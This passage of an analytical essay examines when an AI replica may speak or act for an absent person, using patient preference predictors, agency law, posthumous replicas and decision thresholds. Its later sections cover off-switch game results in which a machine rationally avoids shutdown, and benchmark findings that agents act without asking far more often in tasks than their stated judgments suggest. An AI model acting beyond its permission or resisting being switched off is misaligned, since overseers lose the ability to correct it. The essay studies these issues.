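2. If they do, her family and doctors can read the evidence themselves. The P4 is unnecessary, and worse than the original because it removes the date, the listener and the tone.
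3. If they don't, the P4 fills the gap with patterns from the general text on which its developers first trained it. This is unhelpful, and misleading because the answer appears to come from the patient.
4. So a P4 is always either unnecessary or unhelpful.

The third premise raises the complaint about statistics again. Suppose a model has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. It could predict that a patient who does both would refuse it, and her family couldn't tell that the prediction had nothing to do with her views on life support.

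Marchegiani's main example is Alice, who is unconscious, brain-damaged and permanently paralysed after a car crash. In one version, she told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and "hooked to a machine". What she told her friend is better evidence than any summary of it. In another version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and often said she agreed with it. She had recently confided doubts to a friend, but kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A P4 would probably predict that she still held the old view because it appears more often in her data.

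Marchegiani proposes a *Patient Preference Retriever* instead. It would search Alice's messages and show the relevant ones word for word, with dates and links, sorted into those for and against treatment. It would never write an answer of its own. A search for her views on life support could violate her privacy by revealing to her family her doubts about the church, or an affair, so Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

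The argument is strong against a P4 that gives one answer and no sources. But its second premise is false in general, because several pieces of evidence can be informative together even if none of them settles the matter alone. Alice might never have mentioned life support. But she might have left a hospital early against advice, hated depending on others after she broke her leg, and turned down a treatment that would have made her drowsy. Someone would still have to work out what these facts imply together, and a program might do that better than a grieving relative.

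The retriever leaves the same work to the family. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the signs that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment. But many people who want every possible treatment are also willing to donate their organs after they die. If the 2006 review is right that discussing a patient's wishes doesn't make surrogates more accurate, reading the patient's old messages may not either.

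A model could also combine the two designs. It would retrieve Alice's dated messages, estimate what she would choose, cite the messages behind the estimate, and give no estimate if it found nothing relevant. This would address most of Marchegiani's complaints about hidden sources, although a model can still misread the messages it cites.

### What researchers have tested

No one has reported using a P4 to help decide treatment for a real incapacitated patient. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own design.

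The closest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025). Jox, another critic of the P4, was a co-author. The study used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted people's answers better than their partners did.

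Even the demographic model beat the partners, so the result supports Rid and Wendler's original idea at least as much as it supports the P4. The models were conventional statistical models, not language models trained on a person's messages, and they predicted one yes-or-no answer from people who were able to give it. The 70.6% accuracy is also less impressive if always guessing the most common answer would have been right nearly as often.

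Earp and colleagues also cite the interview-based replicas that reached 85% on a general survey, and suggest that similar accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates'. But the 85% can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68%, because it is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, while the 68% is the share of predictions that were right.

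Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, found that no patient preference predictor had entered clinical use in the 18 years since the first was proposed. They attribute this more to the predictors' design than to ethical or technical problems. In their view, researchers have built elaborate copies of advance directives, which produce a few general preferences and ignore the setting, the time available and the people involved. An Ars Technica article from October 2025, *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, described early steps towards a pilot at an American hospital but no working system.

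It isn't clear what such a program should predict. People who set out to build an aid for resuscitation decisions wrote on a BMJ blog that they could train it to predict the instruction in the patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted, the one that patient and doctor would have agreed on after talking, or whether staff would in fact attempt resuscitation. Earp and colleagues, like Enoch, would set aside a patient's terror of needles, and they want a P4 to predict what fits her deeper values. That is a reasonable aim, but a survey records what people say they would choose, fears included, so a P4 that met the aim could score worse when tested against survey answers.

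Predictions are even harder to test on real patients. If S's doctors withdraw treatment, she dies and nobody learns whether the prediction was right. If a patient recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers would compare predictions from earlier data with what these people say shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover.

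### What carries over to Ines

The order of standards suits a replica well because it puts what Ines told the press office above anything the replica infers about her. The pre-filled directive could also be used with a replica. It would work like the policy card she corrects before she travels, except that the replica would write the first draft.

Marchegiani's retriever would answer the first reporter's question about the sugar tax by sending Ines's published article with its date, much as her own rules require. For reporters, it should search only what she has published.

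The office should also ask Ines whom she trusts. She may prefer her deputy to handle the partner university even if the replica predicts her answers better, just as some patients want their family involved regardless of accuracy. The office needs to know in advance which answer she would want it to follow if the deputy's differs from the replica's.

The medical case for prediction doesn't carry over so easily, because it depends on two facts about S. Nobody can ask her, and her doctors must either continue tube feeding or stop it, so there is no neutral option. If somebody has to guess, a program that is right 71% of the time is better than relatives who are right 68% of the time. Ines, however, will be back in two weeks. The alternative to using her replica is usually to wait for her own answer, so being slightly more accurate than a relative doesn't justify letting the replica answer for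 her.

Leaving a request unanswered is also likely to do her much less harm than it could do a patient. If the replica tells the second reporter that she is travelling, the article appears without her comment, and if it doesn't sign the campaign's letter, the letter has one fewer name. The request for an extension is more like a medical decision, because the old deadline stands until somebody changes it, and the partner may miss it while waiting for an answer. Even then, someone at the institute can probably deal with the request.

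Of the standards for medical surrogates, best interests applies least well to replicas. A doctor has to treat an unconscious patient even without knowing anything about her values, so it makes sense to ask what would do her the most good. But a replica that doesn't know what Ines thinks of a study doesn't need to invent an opinion that would be good for her reputation.

Replicas have one large advantage over P4s because Ines can check their work when she returns. The office can show her what the replica said, what it held back and what it would have said, and count its mistakes. S's family will never be able to check a P4's prediction with S in this way.

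If Ines were unconscious in hospital instead of travelling, her family would need to make decisions about her treatment, and what she would have chosen would matter a great deal. The institute would still have to meet the partner university's deadline. The board would presumably appoint an acting head, who would decide how to respond based on what the institute needed, and nobody would expect the acting head to answer as if they were Ines.

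## Authority to act for another in law, and what happens at death

An acting head could move the partner university's deadline without knowing what Ines would have said, because the board would have authorized them to decide. This kind of authority falls under the law of agency, which determines when an act by one person (the *agent*) counts as the act of another (the *principal*). American judges often rely on the summary of its rules in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006).

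Suppose the replica has granted the three-week extension in request D, and the partner university has already moved its staff to other work. (Strictly, the institute owes the data, so the institute is the principal and Ines is one of its agents. To keep things simple, treat the commitment as hers.)

### Why the replica is not the agent

In agency law, the principal must agree that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent must agree to do so. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that software can't consent to anything, so it can't enter this relationship. Agency law also relies on the fear of lawsuits and lost pay to deter misconduct by human agents, and software has no such fear.

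Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, gives another reason in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. Only a person can be an agent, meaning a human or an organisation that can hold legal rights and owe obligations. A program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. American legislation on electronic transactions also treats such programs as instruments, even though it calls them "electronic agents".

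This leaves the user of a replica more exposed to liability than the employer of a human. If an employee hurts someone while on a "frolic", the employer may escape liability because the employee wasn't doing their job. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not like that employee, so its user bears the consequences even if nobody foresaw the malfunction. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. Desai and Riedl report that the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and that a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

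DeMott was writing about programs that made deals within fixed limits, long before anyone had a replica. Her view doesn't settle who the user is when a company runs the platform, the press office gives the instructions and the words sound like Ines. The user seems most likely to be whoever operates the replica, not the person it resembles. Otherwise the clone of Dara Khosrowshahi that Uber employees built could commit him to things he had never heard of. The press office operates Ines's replica as a tool, so what matters is whether the office had authority to grant the extension.

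### Whether the extension binds Ines

An agent has *actual authority* if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the agent to act in this way. The belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations", meaning what she has said or done to convey her wishes.

Even if the replica's 98% accuracy made it almost certain that Ines would agree, the press office needed to believe that she wanted *the office* to grant the extension, not just that she would have granted it herself. Her dozen past extensions show how she decides these requests, but they are little evidence of whether she wants anyone else to decide them. The office would have had better evidence if it had granted the last three itself and she had noticed and let them stand. The Restatement's commentary, quoted in DeMott's *Ratification*, treats a principal's acquiescence in similar past acts as relevant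 to what the agent could reasonably believe.

Actual authority can be implied. According to the Restatement, as quoted by Open Casebook, it includes acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Desai and Riedl imagine telling an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has authority to choose a $150 courier over a $75 postal service, because the job was urgent and nobody mentioned cost. By the same reasoning, an office with instructions to answer reporters can phone a colleague to check a date. Those instructions don't imply authority to move another institution's deadline, because doing so doesn't help the office answer reporters.

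Even if Ines had told the office to handle extensions, its authority could end while she was away. The American Law Institute states that authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree to the action. If the office learns that Ines's funder has moved its own deadline forward, it can't rely on her earlier instruction.

Withdrawal works differently in agency law than in Dougherty's and Ichikawa's accounts of consent, because an agent's authority ends only when the agent has notice of the withdrawal. If Ines emails the office to withdraw her permission and the office doesn't open the email for two days, what the replica says during those two days may wrong her and still be authorised in law.

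#### What the partner university could believe

An office without actual authority may still bind Ines through *apparent authority* if the partner university reasonably believes that the office is authorised and that belief is traceable to something Ines said or did.

Having a company email address isn't enough to give someone authority to make contracts for the company. DeMott describes a case in which a man used an email address at a company called Recovery Express to order old railway cars, took them away and paid with a cheque that bounced. He had no position at the company, which had only let him use its office and email. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court said that if an email address were enough, every employee with one, "down to the night watchman", could sign the same contracts as the president.

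Ines would be in a weaker position than Recovery Express if her automatic reply said "My AI replica will deal with your request while I'm away". The partner could reasonably take that to include a routine request about a deadline. Her private rule against changing commitments wouldn't help her, because the partner never saw it. In an old case that DeMott also discusses, Thomas Edison's record company told its agent to hire singers only if their pay depended on the takings. The agent hired them on ordinary terms, and the company had to pay because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

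The replica might also tell the partner that it has authority to agree extensions. If a human agent said this, the statement alone wouldn't establish that authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for the western United States, says that apparent agency can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". But if the replica is only an instrument, a court might treat its claim as if the office had typed it. A replica that overstates its authority could then be more dangerous to Ines than a human assistant who does the same.

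#### Approval after the fact

When Ines returns, she can *ratify* the extension. Ratification affirms an earlier act and gives it the effect it would have had with actual authority, according to the definition quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, the principal must make "a conscious and affirmative decision" with full knowledge of all relevant events.

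A weekly summary could easily fall short of that. If it says "granted one routine extension" and Ines replies "Fine, thanks", she hasn't learned that her analysts will have nothing to do for three weeks. DeMott adds that the approval must specify what it approves, so "I'm happy with everything the replica did" probably wouldn't work either. In one of her examples, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client got the same sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping it. The court refused to treat this as clear ratification, since nothing in the paperwork indicated that taking the money would have that effect.

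Ines's silence could sometimes count as approval, for example if she had always objected promptly and the partner knew it. She might also ratify the extension by keeping a benefit the partner gave in return. Otherwise, DeMott points out, the power to ratify works like a free option, because Ines could wait to see whether the delay turned out to be convenient while the partner had already given up its other plans. She owes both the partner and herself a quick review of the replica's log.

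She may also ratify the extension only because refusing it would now cause more trouble than accepting it. DeMott notes that the law tends to limit how far such reluctant ratification releases the agent from liability.

In agency law, something like broad consent is enough for an agent to make ordinary deals, but conflicts of interest and approval after the fact require something closer to specific consent. If one of the press officers owned a printing firm, Ines's general permission to buy printing wouldn't cover buying it from that firm. She would have to know the facts and agree to that deal, or at least to deals of that type.

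### Acts that nobody else can perform

Some acts don't count unless the person performs them. According to the American Law Institute, if an act is not delegable, an agent who performs it has not performed it for the principal.

Voting in public elections is the usual example of an act that can't be delegated, although countries differ. American voters can't send someone else to vote for them. British voters can appoint a proxy, but the proxy is a particular human the voter has chosen. A replica that filled in Ines's ballot would not have been appointed in this way, even if it predicted her choices perfectly.

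In England, someone else may sign a will for the person making it, but only in that person's presence and at their direction. A replica might correctly predict from Ines's emails that she would leave her house to her niece, but a document based on that prediction would not be her will without her decision.

Sworn testimony is reserved for a different reason. Witnesses report what they saw or heard, and lawyers can question them about it. Ines's replica saw nothing, so if she witnessed a car crash and never wrote about it, the replica could only invent her account. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) discusses a related problem with the testimony of Holocaust survivors. The Shoah Foundation's interactive version of Pinchas Gutter matches each visitor's question to the closest answer he recorded. It uses only his own words, so it can't answer questions he was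 never asked. A generative model could fill those gaps with plausible memories that he never testified to.

#### Promises and apologies

Agents make promises for their principals all the time, since a contract consists largely of promises. The partner university needs an obligation to deliver the data, which can exist whether or not Ines is thinking about the deadline. She does need to find out about the promise, or she may break it unknowingly. But if a friend's husband has died and the replica writes "I'll be there whenever you need me", the friend wants to know what Ines herself intends. The replica can't form that intention for her, even if it can predict that she will form it.

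Apologies divide in a similar way. If the institute publishes a wrong figure, the press office can apologise, because the institute made the mistake and can correct it. If Ines shouted at a colleague before she left, the colleague wants to hear that Ines regrets it. Suppose Ines is still furious on the plane, and the replica correctly predicts that she will be sorry by Thursday. If the replica apologises on Tuesday, it expresses regret that she doesn't yet feel. If Ines rings the office on Thursday and says "Tell her I'm sorry", the replica can pass that on, because she has made the apology herself.

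People can object to AI in personal messages even when the feeling is real. During the 2024 Olympics, Google ran an advertisement in which a father asks its chatbot to help his daughter write a fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Kozlovski and Makhortykh report that Google withdrew it after a backlash, mainly because people thought a fan letter should be personal rather than polished. The girl in the advertisement did at least admire the athlete. An apology that Ines knows nothing about lacks both her words and her regret. (This doesn't apply to "Sorry for the slow reply", which nobody takes as evidence of remorse.)

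### Speechwriters and autopens

Public figures have long put their names to other people's words. A politician normally reads and changes a speechwriter's draft before delivering it, and takes responsibility for the speech by delivering it, even if someone else wrote the best line. People can therefore accept speechwriting and still object when a replica writes for someone who hasn't approved the text.

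Wolters Kluwer's *Who Owns Outputs Generated with AI Twins?* proposes splitting authorship into questions such as who supplied the underlying knowledge, who initiated the output and who takes responsibility for the final version. The article is about copyright, but the questions are also useful here. If the replica comments on yesterday's study, the reporter initiates the comment and Ines supplies the knowledge behind it, but nobody takes responsibility for the final version before it goes out. Some politicians barely look at a speech before giving it, but they can still stop when they reach a sentence they don't believe.

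An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature with a real pen. In 2005, lawyers at the U.S. Justice Department advised that a president may have an aide put the president's signature on a bill if the president has personally decided to sign it. Barack Obama relied on this advice in 2011, when he was in France and a surveillance law was about to expire. If Ines read the campaign's letter on her phone and told the office to sign, the replica could add her name in the same way.

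A person who uses a speechwriter or an autopen still decides what to publish or sign. If the replica signed the letter based on its own prediction, it would also be making that decision for Ines.

### What listeners need to know

Agency law already has rules about disclosure, but they address almost the opposite problem. Desai and Riedl explain that if an agent hides the existence of a principal, the other side can hold the agent to the contract, because it was relying on the agent to perform. With a replica, the partner university knows about the principal, Ines, but may not know that a replica is acting for her, so it may believe that she has considered its request.

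In a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected strongly to this sort of deception, comparing AI systems that pass as human to counterfeit money. A forged banknote harms others besides the person who accepts it, because it makes everyone less willing to trust real notes. Dennett thought "counterfeit people" would damage trust in conversation in the same way, and he wanted the law to punish those who make them or pass them on.

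Yet Dennett had agreed to a replica of himself, a version of GPT-3 that Strasser and two colleagues trained on his writing (Strasser, 2023, *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*). He had the final say on who could use the model and which outputs the researchers published, and they always labelled the outputs as machine-generated. This is consistent with his objection, which is about deceiving the listener. The objection would apply to an unlabelled replica of Ines even though she agreed to it, because she can't waive the reporter's complaint.

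Listeners often can't protect themselves by telling a replica from the real person. Strasser and her colleagues showed people one of Dennett's real answers alongside four from GPT-3. Experts on his work picked the real one 51% of the time, and readers of philosophy blogs 48%. Ordinary participants did about as well as chance, which is 20%. GPT-3 is a very old model, and answers from current ones would presumably be harder to detect.

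Owners have a reason to keep quiet about their replicas. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, cite an experiment in which people trusted email writers less after learning that AI had helped them. They also interviewed 32 social media users about imagined clones of themselves or their friends, and concluded that people tend to act more like their clones to avoid awkward mismatches. If that happens with real replicas, Ines might come home, find that her replica has called a study unconvincing, and defend a view she would never have formed.

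A label that says only "AI-generated" leaves out much of what the partner university needs to know. A better label would be: "This is Ines's AI replica. It can tell you about her published work, but it can't change deadlines. For that, please write to her deputy." This would also make it hard for the partner to claim apparent authority, since it could not reasonably believe that the replica's approval was enough. Desai and Riedl think software can be better than people at this kind of disclosure, because developers can build it into every transaction instead of relying on an agent to be honest.

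### When the principal dies

An agent's actual authority ends when the principal dies, but under the American Law Institute's rule this takes effect only when the agent has notice. If Ines died on Monday and the press office heard on Thursday, a comment it had authority to make on Tuesday would still be authorised. A partner that hadn't heard of her death by Friday might still be able to rely on what the office told it that day. People can sign a power of attorney that continues if they lose mental capacity, but it also ends at death. The executor who then handles their property acts for the estate.

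One reason for the rule is that an agent acts under the principal's control, which ends at death. After Ines dies, she can't read the log, withdraw her permission or ratify a comment. Her replica therefore needs some other basis to keep speaking, such as directions she left, rights that passed to her heirs, or a statute.

#### Directions left in advance

*Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two men who helped make their own replicas while dying. John Vlahos recorded about a dozen hour-long interviews with his son James, who built the "Dadbot" from them. The Dadbot mostly chose among stories, jokes and songs that John had recorded or James had written up. Michael Bommer recorded answers about his life, as well as 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could copy his voice. His replica could also compose new answers using outside language models.

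Both men clearly agreed to what was made, but Bommer's agreement also has to cover what happens after his death. If the company moves his replica to a new model, he can't give the fresh consent that Danaher and Nyholm's principle would require. He could have left directions for this, such as "keep the recordings but switch off the rest if the model changes". His permission also didn't oblige anyone to use the replica, and his wife was unsure whether she would use it after he died.

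#### Relatives and heirs

Joshua Barbeau had no directions to follow when he used a service called Project December to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira. He gave it some of her old messages and a short description, and it generated new messages in her style. He probably knew better than anyone whether they sounded like her, but knowing someone well doesn't give you the authority to speak as them. Shi and DiFranzo found no public record that she had agreed to the simulation.

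Heirs may have legal rights without that knowledge. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask what should happen if relatives use a dead person's duplicate to promote a cause the person opposed. If Ines's brother inherited the rights to her voice and hated the sugar tax, he might be able to license a replica that campaigned against it. His permission would settle the legal claim, but the campaign would still misrepresent her.

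Few services explain who can object. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 products, of which 53 make memorials to or simulations of dead people. Information about consent or authority was missing or vague for 51 of those 53, and information about how to object was missing or vague for 49. Of all 93 products, which also include pet memorials and general tools for copying people, 53 simply relied on the word of whoever uploaded the material. One researcher did most of the judging. The companies may also have safeguards that their websites don't mention, but a relative who has never had an account can only go by the website.

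Shi and DiFranzo conclude that authority over a dead person's replica is spread among several people and can change over time. They want services to record who authorised what, and to let affected relatives ask for a review or a correction without giving each of them a veto. That would help a dead man's sister to be heard, but it doesn't determine whose wishes should prevail if she wants the replica deleted and his widow talks to it every night.

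#### What the statutes cover

Under California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead person's voice or likeness in a film or sound recording without the rights holders' consent can owe them $10,000 or more. The law makes exceptions for uses such as news and satire. Protection lasts for 70 years after death, but only for people whose identity had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. The law would apply to a studio that wants to use a replica of a dead actor in a sequel, but it probably wouldn't apply to a private chatbot that writes like Ines, because she was not famous and her written opinions are neither a voice nor a likeness.

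New York has had a law about replicas of dead performers since 2021. European data protection law gives living people rights over their personal data but leaves the data of the dead to each country. Shi and DiFranzo also list Chinese rules that require labels on synthetic media. In March 2024, videos appeared on Chinese platforms in which the dead singer and actor Qiao Renliang greeted his fans. His father asked for the videos to be removed, saying that nobody had consulted the family. Labelling the videos as synthetic would not have resolved that objection.

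### The Pelkey video

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, spent two years working on her statement for the sentencing. According to CBS News, she struggled until she thought about what her brother would say, and then the words came easily. She and her husband made an AI video in which a likeness of Pelkey read her script in a copy of his voice and forgave Horcasitas. Duffy reports in *His family used AI to bring him to the courtroom* that Wales said she knew her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, but she wasn't ready to do so herself.

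The video was a recording of a fixed script, so it wasn't a replica in the full sense, and Pelkey had never agreed to it. But the script relied on the same kind of guess as a replica does. In May 2025 the judge, Todd Lang, told the family "I love that AI" and said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. The ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* quotes these remarks and notes that Horcasitas's sentence, ten and a half years, was a year longer than prosecutors had asked for.

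The defendant's lawyer, Jason Lamm, told FOX 10 Phoenix that AI can make a likeness say "absolutely anything you want" (*Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism*). On appeal, the state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited as the sister's work and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings (*Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, Mealey's, 2026).

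On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the judges found that the video was unreliable and that the trial judge was wrong to rely on it. They noted that no Arizona court had dealt with such a video before.

The family was right that nobody had hidden anything, because the figure in the video began by saying it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". The judge knew this and still spoke of Pelkey's forgiveness as though Pelkey had given it. This is only one judge's remark, but it suggests that a label may not stop people from treating a prediction as the person's own act.

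Wales may well have been right that her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, but he never did, and nobody else could do it for him. She could have told Horcasitas in court that her brother would have forgiven him and that she had not yet done so herself. The judge would then have heard the same prediction and learned that the sister who wrote the words of forgiveness did not yet share them, and the defence could have identified her as the source of the prediction.

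## When a replica should act, ask or decline

So far Ines has been out of reach. Suppose instead that she carries a satellite phone, so the replica can ask her questions, though each one interrupts her work. For each request, the replica can then go ahead, ask her first or decline.

### A rule with two thresholds

Let p be the probability that Ines would approve of a particular reply, and B the benefit of sending a reply she approves of. L is the loss from sending one she would have rejected. Asking her costs c, which includes the interruption and the delay. The three options are worth, on average:

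- **Acting:** pB − (1 − p)L
- **Asking:** pB − c, because the replica goes ahead only if she says yes
- **Declining:** 0

Acting and asking have the same expected benefit, pB, so acting is better than asking when its expected loss, (1 − p)L, is smaller than c. This is true when p exceeds 1 − c/L. Asking is better than declining when p exceeds c/B.

Suppose p = 0.9, B = 10 and c = 2.

| | L = 100 | L = 5 |
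|---|---|---|
| Acting | 9 − 10 = −1 | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 |
| Asking | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Declining | 0 | 0 |
| Acting beats asking if p exceeds | 0.98 | 0.6 |

The predicted chance that Ines would approve is 90% in both columns. That is high enough for a reply that would only irritate her if it were wrong, but far too low for one that could damage her reputation in a newspaper.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used thresholds of this kind in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was moderate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. Horvitz points out that the thresholds should depend on circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so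 the program should be more certain before it acts in that case.

The formula treats Ines's answer as a yes or a no, so it understates how useful asking is. She might say "yes, but cut the second sentence". *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that allows for such answers. It lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's answer to a question in each case, and estimates how much better its action would be with that answer. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a test on household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as the researchers increased the models'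 reasoning effort.

When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, the assistant often had nothing to gain by asking first. The same would be true of a draft that only Ines sees, but not of a comment to a reporter, which the newspaper might print before she could correct it.

### When the replica is too sure of itself

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Suppose L = 100 and the replica estimates p at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.9. It will act and lose 1 on average, when asking would have gained 7. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the replica estimates p at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.99, it will ask and gain 7.9 on average, when acting would have gained 8.9.

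It is also hard to show that a replica deserves trust at the 98% level. Correctly predicting how Ines would mark fifty drafts would prove little, because a replica that is right only 95% of the time would still do so about once in thirteen tries. It would take about 150 correct predictions in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, and even that result would apply only to requests like the ones in the test.

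Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, tested replicas that answer only when they are confident. They recruited 88 people who answer surveys for money. Each answered 25 questions about themselves and three sets of survey questions, and then a replica running on GPT-4o predicted their answers to 43 more. If the model gave its chosen answer a probability above 75%, it filled that answer in. Otherwise the person answered.

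The replicas filled in 51.1% of the answers. On a seven-point scale, these were off by an average of 0.97 points, compared with 1.22 for the replicas' predictions on all the questions. The model's confidence was therefore informative, but its confident answers were still off by about a point on average. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. A bigger problem for Ines is that Chan and colleagues used the same 75% threshold for every question. That is reasonable in a survey, where no single answer matters much, but under the rule above, the threshold should rise with the damage a wrong answer could do.

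### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a simple model to show why a machine that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to defer to that person. In the model, a robot is trying to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how much the human would value a proposed action. Call this value U. The robot has three choices:

1. It can act at once, which yields U.
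2. It can tell the human its plan and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead only when U is positive. Waiting therefore yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so it is never worse than the other two choices. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

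With Ines's numbers, U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth −1, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 9. This is the threshold rule with c = 0, meaning that asking has no downside. The threshold for acting without asking is then 100%, so a robot gains by waiting unless it is certain.

A machine has less reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For the same reason, a replica might stop asking Ines. Suppose L = 5 and she is tired enough to give the wrong answer one time in ten. Even if asking took no time or effort, it would be worth only 8.05, less than the 8.5 from acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a machine will leave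 its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Another difficulty arises when the machine has information the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the best strategy for the pair can then include the machine avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. If the replica has found a coding error in yesterday's study that Ines hasn't heard about, she might veto a criticism she would otherwise welcome. Telling her about the error would be the natural fix, but the same paper finds that allowing limited communication can sometimes make the machine defer less.

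Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent a machine's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not much use. This applies to replicas too. But in all these games the human's answer matters because it is evidence of what the human wants, and for a replica that is only part of why it matters. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) puts it, "A mandate is not only an inferred preference."

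### Acts that need permission whatever the odds

If p = 1, acting is worth B and asking is worth B − c, so under the rule the replica should never ask. That can't be right for the campaign's letter, because predicting that someone would approve doesn't give the replica their permission.

The rule has an even stranger consequence when the replica can't reach her. Acting then beats declining if p exceeds L/(B + L), which is 91% when B = 10 and L = 100. Under the rule, a replica that is 95% sure of her approval should ask her first when she has her phone, but go ahead when she has left it at home. That may be sensible for an assistant told to keep the office stocked with paper, but it makes no sense for the letter, because leaving her phone at home doesn't give anyone the power to sign for her.

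One could fix the formula by subtracting an extra amount, V, whenever the replica acts without permission, even if Ines would have approved. If V is larger than c, asking always scores higher than acting. But testing how well the replica predicts Ines can't show how large V should be, because V depends on who is entitled to decide.

Checking permission first is simpler. If Ines has permitted this kind of act, the replica can use the thresholds to decide whether to go ahead. If she hasn't, it must choose between asking and declining. Her approval isn't enough for an act that counts only if she performs it herself, such as voting.

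### Whether AI models ask when they should

Most of the evidence about when models ask comes from agents that manage files, calendars and purchases, not from replicas. *DelegationBench*, from October 2026, contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models judged every scenario five times.

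The most useful part is a set of 48 matched pairs, in which the two scenarios are meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, the user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder", and the agent either moves a file to the Trash, where the user can still restore it, or deletes it permanently. Twelve pairs vary each of four features:

| Feature | Change in how often models chose to act (percentage points) |
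|---|---|
| The user didn't ask for this action | −78.3 to −100 |
| The action can't be undone | −16.7 to −63.3 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65.0 |
| Other people will see the result | −16.7 to +1.7 |

The models responded in almost the same way whether or not other people would see the result. That is a serious gap for a replica, because other people see nearly everything it produces, and a remark that is harmless in a note to Ines can embarrass her in a newspaper. This evidence is limited because the twelve visibility pairs came from only three families of scenarios, and they measure whether a model reacted to an audience, not whether it should have.

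The models also asked less often when they had to do the work themselves. A second test turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks, with simulated tools and an option to ask the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 32.5% to 20.0%, and the rate fell for all ten models. The reason for the drop isn't clear, because the tasks differed from the judgments in several ways, such as not showing the model a proposed action or mentioning permission. But if an office tests its replica by asking "would you check with Ines before doing this?", the replica may later check much less often than its answer suggests.

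Models did far better with written rules. When a stated policy settled the matter, three of them chose correctly between acting and asking 97.3% to 100% of the time. Ines should therefore write "ask me before you sign anything" instead of relying on the replica to work out that it should ask before signing. This won't help with requests that her rules don't clearly cover, and the models did worst on those.

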